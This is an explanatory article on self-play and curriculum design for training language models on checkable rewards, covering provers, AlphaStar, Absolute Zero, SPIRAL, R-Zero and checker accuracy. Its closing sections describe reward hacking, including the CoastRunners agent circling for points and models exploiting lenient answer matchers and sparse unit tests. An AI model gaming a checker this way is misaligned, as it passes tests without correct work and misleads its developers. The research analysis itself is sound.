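Larger provers have moved further towards writing whole proofs. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, released in April 2025, learned from proofs made by two other models. A general language model split each proof into intermediate statements, and a smaller prover filled them in. DeepSeek then trained the model by reinforcement learning on complete proofs and reported a score of 88.9% on miniF2F. ByteDance's Seed-Prover, announced in July 2025, writes and proves intermediate lemmas, then revises its proof using Lean's error messages. ByteDance reported that it solved about half of PutnamBench, compared with AlphaProof's 56.1% on a smaller selection of the problems. The problem sets and budgets differ, so neither approach has a clear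 lead.

Seed-Prover still searches in a loose sense, because it tries different lemmas and drafts and keeps those that work. But it works in larger steps than AlphaProof. Seed-Prover writes long stretches of proof before Lean checks them for errors, whereas AlphaProof has Lean check each tactic before the model proposes the next.

The 2025 olympiad weakened the case for step-by-step search even more. A version of Google DeepMind's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI reasoning model each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 of 42 points, enough for gold. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limit. The year before, AlphaProof had needed human translators and days per problem. The olympiad's coordinators graded Google's solutions, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its own.

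Neither company published enough detail about its method to rule out some kind of search. Google said that its model explores several possible solutions in parallel and combines them before it answers. This restores the breadth of search that a single chain of thought lacks, but it isn't AlphaZero's tree search. Google gave no indication that it used visit counts as training targets.

Lean checked every step of AlphaProof's 2024 proofs, whereas people had to read the 2025 proofs to find out whether they were right. But this advantage comes from Lean's kernel, not from tree search, and a prover that writes whole proofs in Lean has it too.

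## Where do the problems come from when there is no opponent?

AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess, all from the same starting position, and nobody had to write exercises for it. Each position posed a new problem, what to play next, and the opponent's replies and a little random noise kept producing positions it had not met before. A language model that trains on checkable answers has no such source of problems, so its developers have to find questions and keep them at the right difficulty.

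### What a matched opponent supplies

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, explain why difficulty matters with the formula behind Elo ratings. If f is a player's rating, the probability that player v beats player w is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(f(v) − f(w))))

where α sets the scale. A learner needs to know how much its chance of winning would rise if it played slightly better, which is the slope of this curve, α · P(1 − P). Against an equal opponent, P is 0.5 and the slope is 0.25α. With an 800-point lead, P is 0.99 and the slope is only about 0.01α, or 25 times smaller. The learner wins almost regardless of what it does, so the results teach it very little. The same is true against an opponent 800 points stronger.

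In self-play the opponent is the learner's latest version, so P, the learner's chance of winning, returns to about 0.5 after every improvement. Balduzzi and colleagues call this open-ended learning, because the training produces a sequence of objectives instead of pursuing a fixed one.

### Strategies that go round in circles

Self-play assumes that a player who beats the previous version also beats all earlier versions. This fails in rock-paper-scissors, where a program that always plays rock learns to switch to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock, and each new version beats the last without getting any better. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every two-player zero-sum game of this kind is the sum of a transitive part, in which a single rating decides who wins, and a cyclic part, in which each player's wins against some opponents balance its losses to others. In two resource-allocation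 games with a large cyclic part, training against a varied population worked much better than self-play.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) showed in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that Go also contains a cycle, at least 2^1000 strategies long. Suppose every strategy has a number and spells it out with its early moves. Once both players know the two numbers, they look up in a shared table which of them should win, and the other plays to lose. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including one enormous cycle. By placing stones on only half of the board, each Go player can send at least 1,000 bits before the result is settled, which is enough for 2^1000 different numbers.

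No sensible person would play this way, and Czarnecki and colleagues place such strategies at middling skill. They hypothesize that real games are shaped like a spinning top, with a wide middle full of cycles and a narrow tip where the strongest strategies differ mainly in skill. Their measurements on nine games fit this shape. If they are right, a learner can get stuck cycling through strategies in the wide part, and it needs a group of opponents to get out. They proved that, in a simplified version of the top, training converges if each new strategy has to beat every member of a group at least as large as the layer the group starts from.

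### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind ran into this problem with StarCraft II, a real-time war game in which each type of unit is strong against some types and weak against others. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), even training against a mixture of all earlier versions did not produce strong agents. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe the remedy, a *league* of twelve agents that learned at the same time:

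- Three main agents, one for each of the game's races, tried to beat everyone. They met an opponent more often if it tended to beat them, and they also played against themselves.
- Three main exploiters played only against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- Six league exploiters looked for weaknesses that the whole league shared.

The agents regularly added frozen copies of themselves to the league, which grew to almost 900 players in 44 days. Each agent trained on 32 TPUs, and the league used about 17,000 TPU days in total. The finished AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players on the game's official server. In a smaller experiment, agents trained by plain self-play also reached a high rating but lost more of their ability to beat past versions.

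In StarCraft, the variety in the curriculum came partly from the league and partly from human games. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units plays worse at first if it tries air units, and it is very unlikely to stumble on the thousands of steps needed to use them well. All the agents therefore started by imitating human games, and were penalized for drifting too far from the imitation. Imitation alone put AlphaStar above 84% of players.

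### What self-play missed in Go

An attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, cast doubt on whether plain self-play is sufficient for Go. KataGo trains much as AlphaZero did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary by AlphaZero's method, except that it always played against a frozen KataGo network. Trained with less than 14% of KataGo's training compute, the adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It won 72% even when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move.

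Most amateurs can beat the adversary at Go. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a threat that KataGo doesn't detect in time. Human experts have learned the method and used it, without a computer's help, to beat several superhuman programs.

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats any human amateur, and amateurs beat the adversary. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence against the narrow tip of the spinning top. It rules out the strict version, in which a strong strategy beats every weaker one. It is weaker evidence against the general shape, since KataGo still beats nearly every opponent that wasn't trained specifically against it.

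Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs to KataGo. KataGo's developers had already added ring positions to its self-play, which stopped the original adversary completely. After further training with 8% as much compute as the defence, that adversary won 92% of games. After nine rounds of alternately training KataGo and its attacker, a new adversary trained with less than 5% of the defender's compute won 81% of games. Replacing KataGo's neural network with one of a different design didn't help either.

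Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play may discourage exploration because the learner's only opponent has the same strength and way of thinking. If so, a copy of the learner can pose problems of the right difficulty, but not ones that both copies overlook.

### Why a list of problems wears out

Developers who train models on verifiable rewards usually start from a fixed list of questions. The model's pass rate on a question, p, takes the place of the probability of winning, and the learning signal again depends on p(1 − p), the variance of a reward of 0 or 1. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that for GRPO without its drift penalty, the gradient from a question can't exceed a constant times the standard deviation of the rewards in its group of sampled answers. That limit is highest when half the answers are correct.

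A matched opponent keeps the learner near this point. A question doesn't get harder, so training pushes its pass rate p towards 1. With eight answers, all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^8 and all are right with probability p^8, and in either case every advantage is zero. The table follows one question as the model improves. The last column adds up the sizes of the eight advantages, averaged over all possible groups. The sum for any one group is at most 8.

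| Pass rate | All eight wrong | All eight right | Groups with a signal | Average total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 66.3% | about 0% | 33.7% | 1.9 |
| 0.50 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99.2% | 7.4 |
| 0.99 | about 0% | 92.3% | 7.7% | 0.4 |

A question is about 18 times more useful at a pass rate of 0.50 than at 0.99. At 0.99, the model has to write about 100 answers on average to get one group of answers it can learn from, and each answer takes as much compute to generate as it does at 0.50.

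*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested the extreme case by training only on problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had got either always right or always wrong in 512 attempts. There were 190 of these, taken from the MATH set of competition problems. During training, the advantages vanished and the drift penalty dominated the updates, so such problems mostly hold the model close to its starting point.

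Public training sets are small compared with what self-play generates. The MATH training set has 7,500 problems, and another widely used set, DAPO-Math-17K, has about 17,000. DeepSeek's private set for R1-Zero was larger, with about 208,000 questions, judging from the published length of the training run. AlphaGo Zero had roughly a billion positions to learn from after three days of self-play.

### Training on one problem

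If the number of problems were the main limit, training on a single question should fail. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small base model specialised in mathematics.

| Training problems | MATH500 | Average of six mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 17.6% |
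| 1 | 73.6% | 35.7% |
| 2 | 74.8% | 36.6% |
| 1,209 | 73.6% | 35.9% |

One problem that worked well for training is to find the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail, where the pressure varies with the sail's area and the cube of the wind speed. The answer is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.70. The base model could already do every step reliably except the last, and it answered 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8% of attempts. Training on this problem worked even though the stored answer, 12.8, was slightly wrong and the model gave it in only 6.3% of attempts.

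Training on just one problem raised the model's MATH500 score by 30 points or more for nearly every problem the researchers tried. The exceptions were problems so hard that the model rarely earned a reward, as the zero-signal result predicts. The model's accuracy on its training problem approached 100% within 100 steps, but its test scores kept rising for more than a thousand steps after that. On some training problems, the model eventually surrounded the correct calculation with unreadable text in several languages, but its answers to test questions stayed normal.

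Training on a single problem about sails raised the model's scores in every branch of mathematics on the test. That problem can't have taught the model geometry or number theory, so most of the gain must come from making better use of what it already knew. The researchers found that a large part of the improvement, with one problem or with the full set, came from the model learning to format its answers properly. When they removed the reward and kept only a term that encourages varied output, the MATH500 score still rose by 27.4 points, nearly three quarters of the gain from training on one problem with the reward.

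This weakens the case that long lists of problems matter, at least for a small model's first gains. On the 1,209 problems, test scores stopped improving after about 1,000 steps, before the model had mastered the training problems, so it had not run out of problems to learn from. But the experiment is weak evidence about a model that already makes full use of its pretraining and has to learn something new. Such a model presumably needs problems that require the new skill, and those hard problems are the most likely to give no signal.

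### Choosing problems of the right difficulty

Developers can make a list of questions last longer by using their compute on those of middling difficulty. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the trade-offs between ways of doing this. The simplest, from a training recipe called DAPO, is to answer extra questions and discard the groups of answers that are all right or all wrong, but the model still has to write every discarded answer. Another is to periodically test the model on the whole list and drop the questions that have become trivial or are still hopeless, but the results go out of date almost immediately because the model keeps changing between tests. The paper's own method uses a separate estimator to predict the pass rate before the model answers. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) lists many more variants, including one that picks questions in proportion to p(1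 − p), where p is the pass rate, and one that favors questions with pass rates near 0.5.

All these methods depend on how hard a question is for the current model, and measuring that takes many attempts. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) tested a model of half a billion parameters on 1,023 MATH problems. They called a problem hard if the model solved it at most 10% of the time, then repeated the measurement to see whether it picked out the same problems. With 8 to 16 attempts per problem, the overlap between two sets of hard problems was only 0.63 to 0.73, where 1 means identical. They estimated that an overlap of 0.90 would take 242 attempts per problem.

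An earlier study's rule also drops a problem if any training run produced no reward for it. When Chakma and colleagues applied this rule to their five training runs, it removed 218 problems, but the model solved 116 of them at least once in 128 later attempts. Such mistakes are easy to make because, as the table above shows, a question with a pass rate of 0.05 gets no correct answer in two thirds of groups of eight attempts.

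Selecting problems also can't produce a signal from a question the model never solves. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a teacher to get around this. They gave the model 256 attempts at each problem with each of three random seeds, and sorted the problems by how long the first correct answer took to appear. They then picked ten problems the model had barely solved and ten it had just failed to solve, trained it briefly on worked solutions from the teacher, and returned to GRPO. After three rounds, the share of test problems solved at least once in 256 attempts was 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models, averaged over five models. The new ideas came from the teacher, though, so the method makes a list of problems more useful but still needs outside help.

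### Three ways to make more problems

Many tasks require more than a list of questions and answers. A model learning to use tools, for example, needs a *training environment*, which combines a set of starting situations, a program that responds to each action, and a checker. The rules of Go provide all three, but for other tasks someone has to build them. The tasks themselves can come from three sources.

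AlphaProof's developers got 80 million Lean statements by translating about a million problems written in ordinary language. The translated problems have the same range and gaps as the human originals. In *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Zhao, Shen and colleagues translated existing geometry problems into a formal language and obtained 7,000 with solutions, but few were at expert level.

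A program or a language model can generate new problems by changing the assumptions of a known one, as in AlphaProof's training on variants of a single theorem. This helps most when the original is too hard, because some variants will be easier. In Lean, a variant needs no answer key, because Lean can check a proof or disproof of it. A variant of a word problem has a new answer, which a person or program must work out correctly before the checker can use it.

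Zhao and colleagues also generated problems by program, for InternGeometry, a language model that works with a geometry engine. Their generator draws a random figure, adds extra points and lines, and uses the engine to find true statements about the figure whose proofs require those additions. The number of steps in the engine's proof measures the difficulty. After each round of training, the researchers adjusted the required number of steps to keep the average size of the advantages as large as possible. When the reward is 0 or 1, this average is largest at a pass rate of one half.

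This is the closest of the three to a matched opponent, because the difficulty rises with the model's ability. InternGeometry solved 44 of 50 olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, against 42 for AlphaGeometry 2. It trained on about 13,000 problems, including 6,000 that the program had generated, while AlphaGeometry 2 used 300 million. The comparison somewhat favors InternGeometry, because it began as a 32-billion-parameter language model that could already reason and had up to 256 attempts per problem. The rising difficulty mattered, because when the researchers trained directly on hard problems, the model completed few of them and learned poorly, and when they used only easy ones, it did much worse on olympiad problems.

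The method depends on a program that can produce true statements and measure how hard they are, which geometry happens to allow. The difficulty rises only in the direction the designers chose, here towards longer proofs. Most of the olympiad problems that InternGeometry failed to solve involve calculations that its engine can't express, so practice on the engine's own problems could not have prepared it for them.

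## Can a language model be its own opponent?

Few subjects have a problem generator like InternGeometry's, but a language model can write problems on almost anything, so several groups have had the model write its own. One group returned to the older idea of having the model play games against itself.

### A model that writes its own puzzles

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave a single model two roles. As *proposer*, it writes a short Python program and an input, and an interpreter runs the program to get the output. As *solver*, it is given part of this puzzle and has to supply the rest. It may have to predict the output, or find an input that produces a given output, and any input that works earns the reward. It may also have to write the program from a short description and half of a set of input-output pairs, and it succeeds only if the program also reproduces the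 other half.

The interpreter does away with the answer key, much as Lean does for AlphaProof. It is harder to decide what should earn the proposer a reward. An opponent in Go simply tries to win, but a proposer that only tried to defeat the solver would write impossible puzzles. Zhao and colleagues have the solver attempt each puzzle n times, measure the share of successes r̄, and set

proposer reward = 1 − r̄ if r̄ is between 0 and 1, and 0 if r̄ is exactly 0 or 1

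The proposer's reward is 0.9 for a puzzle that the solver gets right once in ten attempts and 0.1 for one that it gets right nine times. The reward is therefore highest for puzzles that the solver barely solves, although the researchers describe it as a preference for moderate difficulty. A puzzle that the solver never gets right earns nothing, however, so very hard puzzles have a low average reward. If the solver's true pass rate is p and it makes n attempts, the average reward is 1 − p − (1 − p)ⁿ. With ten attempts, this is highest at a pass rate of about 23%, while a puzzle with a pass rate of 1% earns only 0.09 on average. The solver's learning signal peaks at 50%, so the proposer aims for puzzles somewhat harder than the ones the solver learns most from.

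Training started from one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, though the model could have started without it. The prompt for each new puzzle includes a few of the proposer's earlier puzzles and an instruction to write something different.

The starting models were Qwen2.5-7B and its code-specialised variant, Qwen2.5-7B-Coder. The overall score averages results on three programming and six mathematics benchmarks. The code variant rose from 40.2 to 50.4. Zhao and colleagues compare this with 48.6 for the best earlier model of its size, which was trained on 57,000 human-curated problems but started from the general version of Qwen2.5-7B. From that same starting point, Absolute Zero reached only 46.8. The ordinary instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B scores 46.7, so conventional training gives about the same improvement.

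The transfer to mathematics looks more impressive, but the comparison is uneven. The model practised only on code, yet its average mathematics score rose by 10.9 points when it started from the general base model and by 15.2 when it started from the code version. Six models trained on human-written programming problems gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics. Four of the six started from the instruction-tuned model, which already scored 37.0 in mathematics against 27.5 for the general base model, so they had less of the easy improvement left to make.

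### Playing poker to learn mathematics

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the opponent by having a model play against itself in three small text games: TicTacToe, a simple negotiation game, and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. Each player writes its reasoning and then a move. At the end, a policy-gradient step reinforces what the winner wrote and discourages what the loser wrote.

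Because the model plays both sides, an advantage from moving first or second can look like skill. Suppose the first player averages +0.2 per game and the second −0.2. SPIRAL subtracts a separate running average for each position in each game, so a win worth 1 counts as 0.8 for the first player and 1.2 for the second. Without these separate baselines, the model's chains of thought shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and it gave bare answers such as "bet".

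Self-play kept the games close, as it does in Go. At three points in training, the model won 52.3%, 51.7% and 50.9% of its games against the version of itself from 16 steps earlier. A model that trained against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5%, but it improved less on reasoning tests than the self-play model did. Training against random moves did not help.

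Over 400 training steps, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight tests, mostly of mathematics and science, rose from 34.0 to 44.5. Its score on the 2024 AIME doubled, from 9.6% to 19.7%. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the average to 43.4, which is surprising because the game has only three cards.

Liu and colleagues think that the games teach habits of reasoning. For example, a player who holds the jack, the lowest card, and faces a bet can compare two cases and see that calling is certain to lose two chips while folding loses one. The researchers had GPT-4.1 label the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions, while expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. These results are consistent with transfer, but they are weak evidence that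 the games taught the habits, because text written by people is full of case-by-case analysis and any training that encourages longer reasoning might bring out more of it.

Other results suggest that much of the gain came from making existing abilities easier to use. Fine-tuning the same base model on 25,000 games played by a larger model raised its score to 39.7, achieving more than half the gain from self-play. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which its developers had already tuned, gained only 2.0 points from self-play, and a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 gained 1.4. The main results don't include a model trained on human mathematics problems, so we can't tell from them whether poker is better practice than mathematics.

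The self-play model also did only slightly better at games than an ordinary instruction-tuned model, winning 59.5% of its matches against Gemini-2.0-Flash, averaged over six games, compared with 57.6%. *GameSmith* (2026) tries to scale up this kind of training with synthesised games, which would at least let models train on more than a few simple games.

### Bugs and theorems

The proposer and solver can also work on material closer to the skill developers want. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trains one agent to insert bugs into real code repositories and then repair them. Tests define each bug, so a program can check whether a repair works. The agent needs the source code and its dependencies but no human-written bug reports.

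The trained agent gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, and 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout the run, it stayed ahead of an agent trained on human-curated issues and tests, even though both benchmarks describe the problems in ordinary language and self-play never did. This is the strongest result for self-play among the experiments that include such a baseline. The close similarity between the practice tasks and the final ones may help explain it.

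Mathematicians also set themselves problems, often by varying known results. Dong and Ma (2025) copy this practice in *STP*, which trains a model to write formal proofs in Lean. They argue that training on a fixed list of theorems soon levels off because the model finds too few correct proofs of the hard ones to learn from. Their model therefore also writes conjectures, and it learns to write ones that the current prover can only just prove. A false conjecture wastes computing time, but it can't teach the model a false theorem, because Lean accepts only valid proofs. The resulting prover, STP-Lean, which Kim and Yun later improved with tactic-level feedback, beat DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 on miniF2F with the same number of attempts, though the two differ in more than self-play.

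In Go, whatever helps one player hurts the other. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) points out that a conjecturer and a prover instead have different jobs and cooperate. The conjecturer does well when it gives the prover something useful to practise on, so the two are more like a teacher and a student than two opponents.

Several 2026 systems apply the same arrangement to other subjects. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), the proposer writes an optimisation problem in words, together with a mathematical formulation and code that calls an optimisation program. The solver sees only the words and has to reconstruct the formulation and code. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), the proposer writes questions that take several searches to answer, and the solver learns to search for the answers.

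### When the model marks its own work

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed the checker. They made two copies of a base model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the answer key. The Challenger's reward is

1 − 2 · |p̂ − 1/2|

where p̂ is the share of answers that match the most common one. Questions that split the Solver evenly earn the most. The reward aims for the same middle ground as a matched opponent, whereas Absolute Zero pays more for harder puzzles.

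| Attempts that count as successes, out of ten | Absolute Zero's proposer reward | R-Zero's Challenger reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero counts an answer as a success if it is correct, but R-Zero only requires it to agree with the majority. R-Zero also subtracts a penalty when a batch contains many similar questions. The Challenger then writes 8,000 questions, and R-Zero keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers agree. The Solver trains on these questions with GRPO. One round takes 15 training steps.

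The questions that divide the Solver are also the ones on which its majority answer is least reliable. Suppose it gives the same wrong answer six times out of ten and the right answer three times. The wrong answer is then treated as the correct one. In a group of answers with these proportions, the average reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so GRPO gives each wrong answer in the majority an advantage of +0.82 and each right answer an advantage of −1.22, which makes the right answer less likely after training.

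Huang and colleagues measured the accuracy of the answer keys by treating GPT-4o's answers as correct. The keys were 79% accurate in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The questions also got harder, since the Solver from the first round scored 59% on the first set and 47% on the third. GPT-4o makes mistakes too, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the decline fits the explanation that the answer keys get worse as the Challenger makes the questions harder.

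Self-written tests carry a similar risk in programming. *Learning to Solve and Verify* has one model write both code and its tests, and warns that using such data naively often makes errors accumulate. Running the code shows whether it passes the tests but not whether the tests are right. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge that trains alongside the other two roles, so the loop can include tasks that no program can check.

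### Flat scores and odd problems

R-Zero's gains came early and were partly lost. The average mathematics score of Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 42.6 to 48.1 in the first round and to 49.1 by the third, then fell to 46.5 in the fourth. A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after one round. Huang and colleagues conclude that a larger model delays the decline but does not prevent it.

A reliable checker doesn't guarantee steady progress either. In Absolute Zero, the 3-billion-parameter model levelled off on its own kinds of puzzle after about 200 steps, although the larger models were still improving.

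A reward for difficulty also doesn't measure whether a problem is worth solving. On BugSourceBench, a benchmark that compares bugs of different origins, self-play drifted towards bugs that were difficult but unrealistic. The models got better at repairing synthetic bugs and worse at repairing bugs in human-written code. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports a related problem with STP, whose conjectures tend to cluster around a few topics even when the starting statements are varied.

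Variety in the problems seems to matter more than fine-tuning their difficulty, at least in these experiments. When Zhao and colleagues stopped showing the proposer its earlier puzzles, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 46.8 to 43.8. When they trained the solver but not the proposer, the score fell only to 45.4. R-Zero lost 3.3 points without its penalty for similar questions. With an untrained Challenger, R-Zero's 8-billion-parameter Solver still made about two thirds of the improvement it made with a trained one, though the 4-billion-parameter Solver made only a third.

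*CompassPlay* (2026) proposes rewarding the proposer for the direction in which a task changes the solver. This targets the right weakness, since a problem can be hard without teaching anything useful. Most other remedies bring human material back into the loop. For software, adding a small reference set of bugs and rewarding new bugs for resembling them raised the average repair rate by 7 points over plain self-play. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) anchors an R-Zero-style loop with some human examples. According to *SPADE* (2026), PasoDoble kept improving beyond R-Zero's plateau by basing its problems on a store of knowledge from pretraining text.

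### How much data is "zero data"?

"Zero" in these titles refers to the training problems. AlphaZero started with random parameters, but the model in Absolute Zero could already write Python before its first puzzle because it had been pretrained on a great deal of human-written code. The code-specialised model started 3.6 points behind the general one in mathematics and finished 0.7 ahead, so more human code in pretraining made the "zero data" stage work better.

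Outside material often enters during training as well. Wei and colleagues use repositories that people wrote, Dr. Zero depends on an external search environment, and J-Zero uses predefined preference pairs, which record which of two answers is better. These choices are sensible and can save a lot of labelling, but they make the systems less independent of human data than the comparison with AlphaZero suggests.

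Two systems test self-play more strictly. Minimo, an earlier system for formal mathematics, learns to conjecture and prove from scratch and uses tree search, which makes it the theorem prover most similar to AlphaZero. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) applies self-play to pretraining. A generator writes programs for a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and a learner tries to predict the sequences they produce. The generator is rewarded for sequences at the edge of what the learner can predict. The next symbol in each sequence is the answer, so no answer key is needed.

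Neither network trains on natural data, yet the learner's prediction error on several natural datasets changes in a regular way with the amount of self-play. Cowsik and colleagues call this an initial proof of concept. The result shows that self-play can teach something general about patterns without human text, but predicting data better falls far short of solving an olympiad problem.

### Compared with human-written problems

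The scores below use different sets of benchmarks, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Experiment | Starting model | Before | After self-play | After training on human problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 | 48.6 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 | 44.3 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 20.5 |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 | 49.1 | 49.0 |
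| Huang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.6 | 53.6 | 53.2 |

Training by self-play works roughly as well as training on human problems in these experiments. Self-play has a large lead only for the code-specialised model, where the comparison model trained only on programming problems and so got little help with the mathematics half of the score. The R-Zero results are nearly tied, and in another table in the paper human data is slightly ahead for the smaller model, at 50.6 against 49.9.

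Combining self-play with human-labelled problems worked better than using either alone. When Huang and colleagues trained the models on human-labelled problems after R-Zero, the models' best scores were 51.3 and 56.8, 2.4 and 3.7 points above training on human-labelled problems alone. For a developer who already has a good problem set, self-play looks more like a supplement than a replacement.

The models in Absolute Zero, SPIRAL and R-Zero have at most 14 billion parameters, and their training runs were short. Eight of the nine R-Zero researchers worked at Tencent, but we can't tell from a research paper how a company trains its products. It is an open question whether frontier laboratories train their largest models by self-play.

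### What carries over from Go

Self-play with language models can keep the matched difficulty of AlphaZero's games. SPIRAL reproduces it almost exactly, with win rates near 50% throughout training, and rewards for the proposer approximate it. Unlike R-Zero, methods in which an interpreter, a test suite or Lean decides the result also keep the outside correction that stopped AlphaZero from amplifying its own mistakes.

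Systems that write their own problems lack the symmetry of self-play in Go, where a stronger opponent is also a stronger player, so one objective improves both sides. Writing a good problem and solving it are different skills, and someone has to decide what counts as a good problem. Absolute Zero and R-Zero define it differently in their rewards, and the rules of Python or arithmetic don't determine which definition is right.

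Like AlphaGo Zero, SPIRAL uses symmetric self-play. Every game AlphaGo Zero played against itself was practice at Go, the task on which it would be judged. SPIRAL instead trains a language model on poker in the hope of improving its mathematics. Competing against itself directly trains the model's poker, and can improve its mathematics only through whatever the two skills have in common.

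## How exact are the checkers compared with the rules of a game?

When SPIRAL's model wins a hand of Kuhn poker, the win is real because the rules define what winning is. The same is true in Go. The people who beat KataGo by capturing its ring of stones exploited a weakness in its play, but those wins were not scoring errors.

Points in video games are a less reliable reward, and researchers ran into reward hacking in them long before anyone trained language models this way. In a well-known case that OpenAI described in 2016, its agent played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and keep hitting the same targets, and it outscored human players without finishing the race. The game counted the points correctly, but they were only a substitute for racing well, which was what OpenAI wanted.

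A checker for reasoning is a similar substitute, because developers want right answers but the checker rewards whatever passes its test. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) defines a checker's *false-positive rate* as the share of wrong answers it accepts and its *false-negative rate* as the share of right answers it rejects. A model can find the checker's faults without seeing its code, because training makes any rewarded output more likely.

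### From the Lean kernel to a model judge

The table lists the common checkers in order, starting with the one least likely to reward a wrong answer.

| Checker | What it compares | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Lean kernel | A proof with a formal statement | None in the proof, but the statement may not say what its writer meant |
| Answer matcher | A final answer with a stored answer | Rejects right answers in an unexpected form |
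| Unit tests | A program's behaviour with the expected behaviour on chosen inputs | Accept programs that fail on other inputs |
| Model judge | An answer with the question, and usually with a reference answer | Accepts wrong answers |

Lean comes closest to the rules of Go. Its tactics can be long programs with bugs, but they only help to build a *proof term*, a data structure that spells out the whole argument, and Lean's kernel checks the finished term. During search, AlphaProof uses a private axiom to set unfinished goals aside, and a proof that still relied on this axiom would be worthless. Hubert and colleagues therefore used the standard Lean program to recheck every finished proof and confirm that it used only Lean's three accepted axioms. They treat a proof that passes as certainly correct, provided the kernel and the axioms are sound.

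The kernel doesn't check whether the statement is the intended one. Suppose a translator turns a word problem into a Lean statement about a number that is both greater than 5 and less than 3. No such number exists, so any conclusion follows, and the kernel correctly accepts a short proof that has nothing to do with the original problem. Before testing AlphaProof, Hubert and colleagues corrected statements in miniF2F that had contradictory assumptions or were false as written. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman audited five Lean benchmarks in 2026. They reported 4,833 faults and proved 398 of them mechanically, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors. Some of the faults make a benchmark too easy, while others make its problems impossible to prove.

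AlphaProof's translator got 64% of 50 problems from the undergraduate Putnam competition right, little better than its 60% on the olympiad problems. Its mistakes do little harm in training, but they matter when someone wants to know whether the system has solved the original problem. One system that translates answers into Lean before trying to prove them has a precision of 84.5%, so about 15 of every 100 answers it accepts are wrong.

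Answer matchers rarely reward a wrong answer, but they often reject a right one, such as 0.5 when the stored answer is 1/2. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based matchers accept are right, but the matchers accept only 86% to 93% of all the right answers. On general science questions, they accept only 35% to 58% of the right answers. In one audit, four configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the originals. The audit also found a checker that accepts answers that are off by one whenever the stored answer is 10,000 or more, so 12,001 would pass for 12,000.

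The stored answer can also be wrong, like the 12.8 in the sail problem. And a matcher gives a lucky guess the same credit as a solution. A blind guess at a four-option question passes a quarter of the time, though lucky guesses are rare on the AIME, which has 1,000 possible answers.

Unit tests run a program on a limited number of inputs, so they tend to miss mistakes. When researchers expanded the tests for HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems, by a factor of 80, the measured success rate fell by up to 29%. On MBPP, a similar set of problems, 15.3% of a base model's programs passed the original tests but failed an expanded test set. On inspection, only about half of these programs were wrong, so the expanded tests also rejected correct programs.

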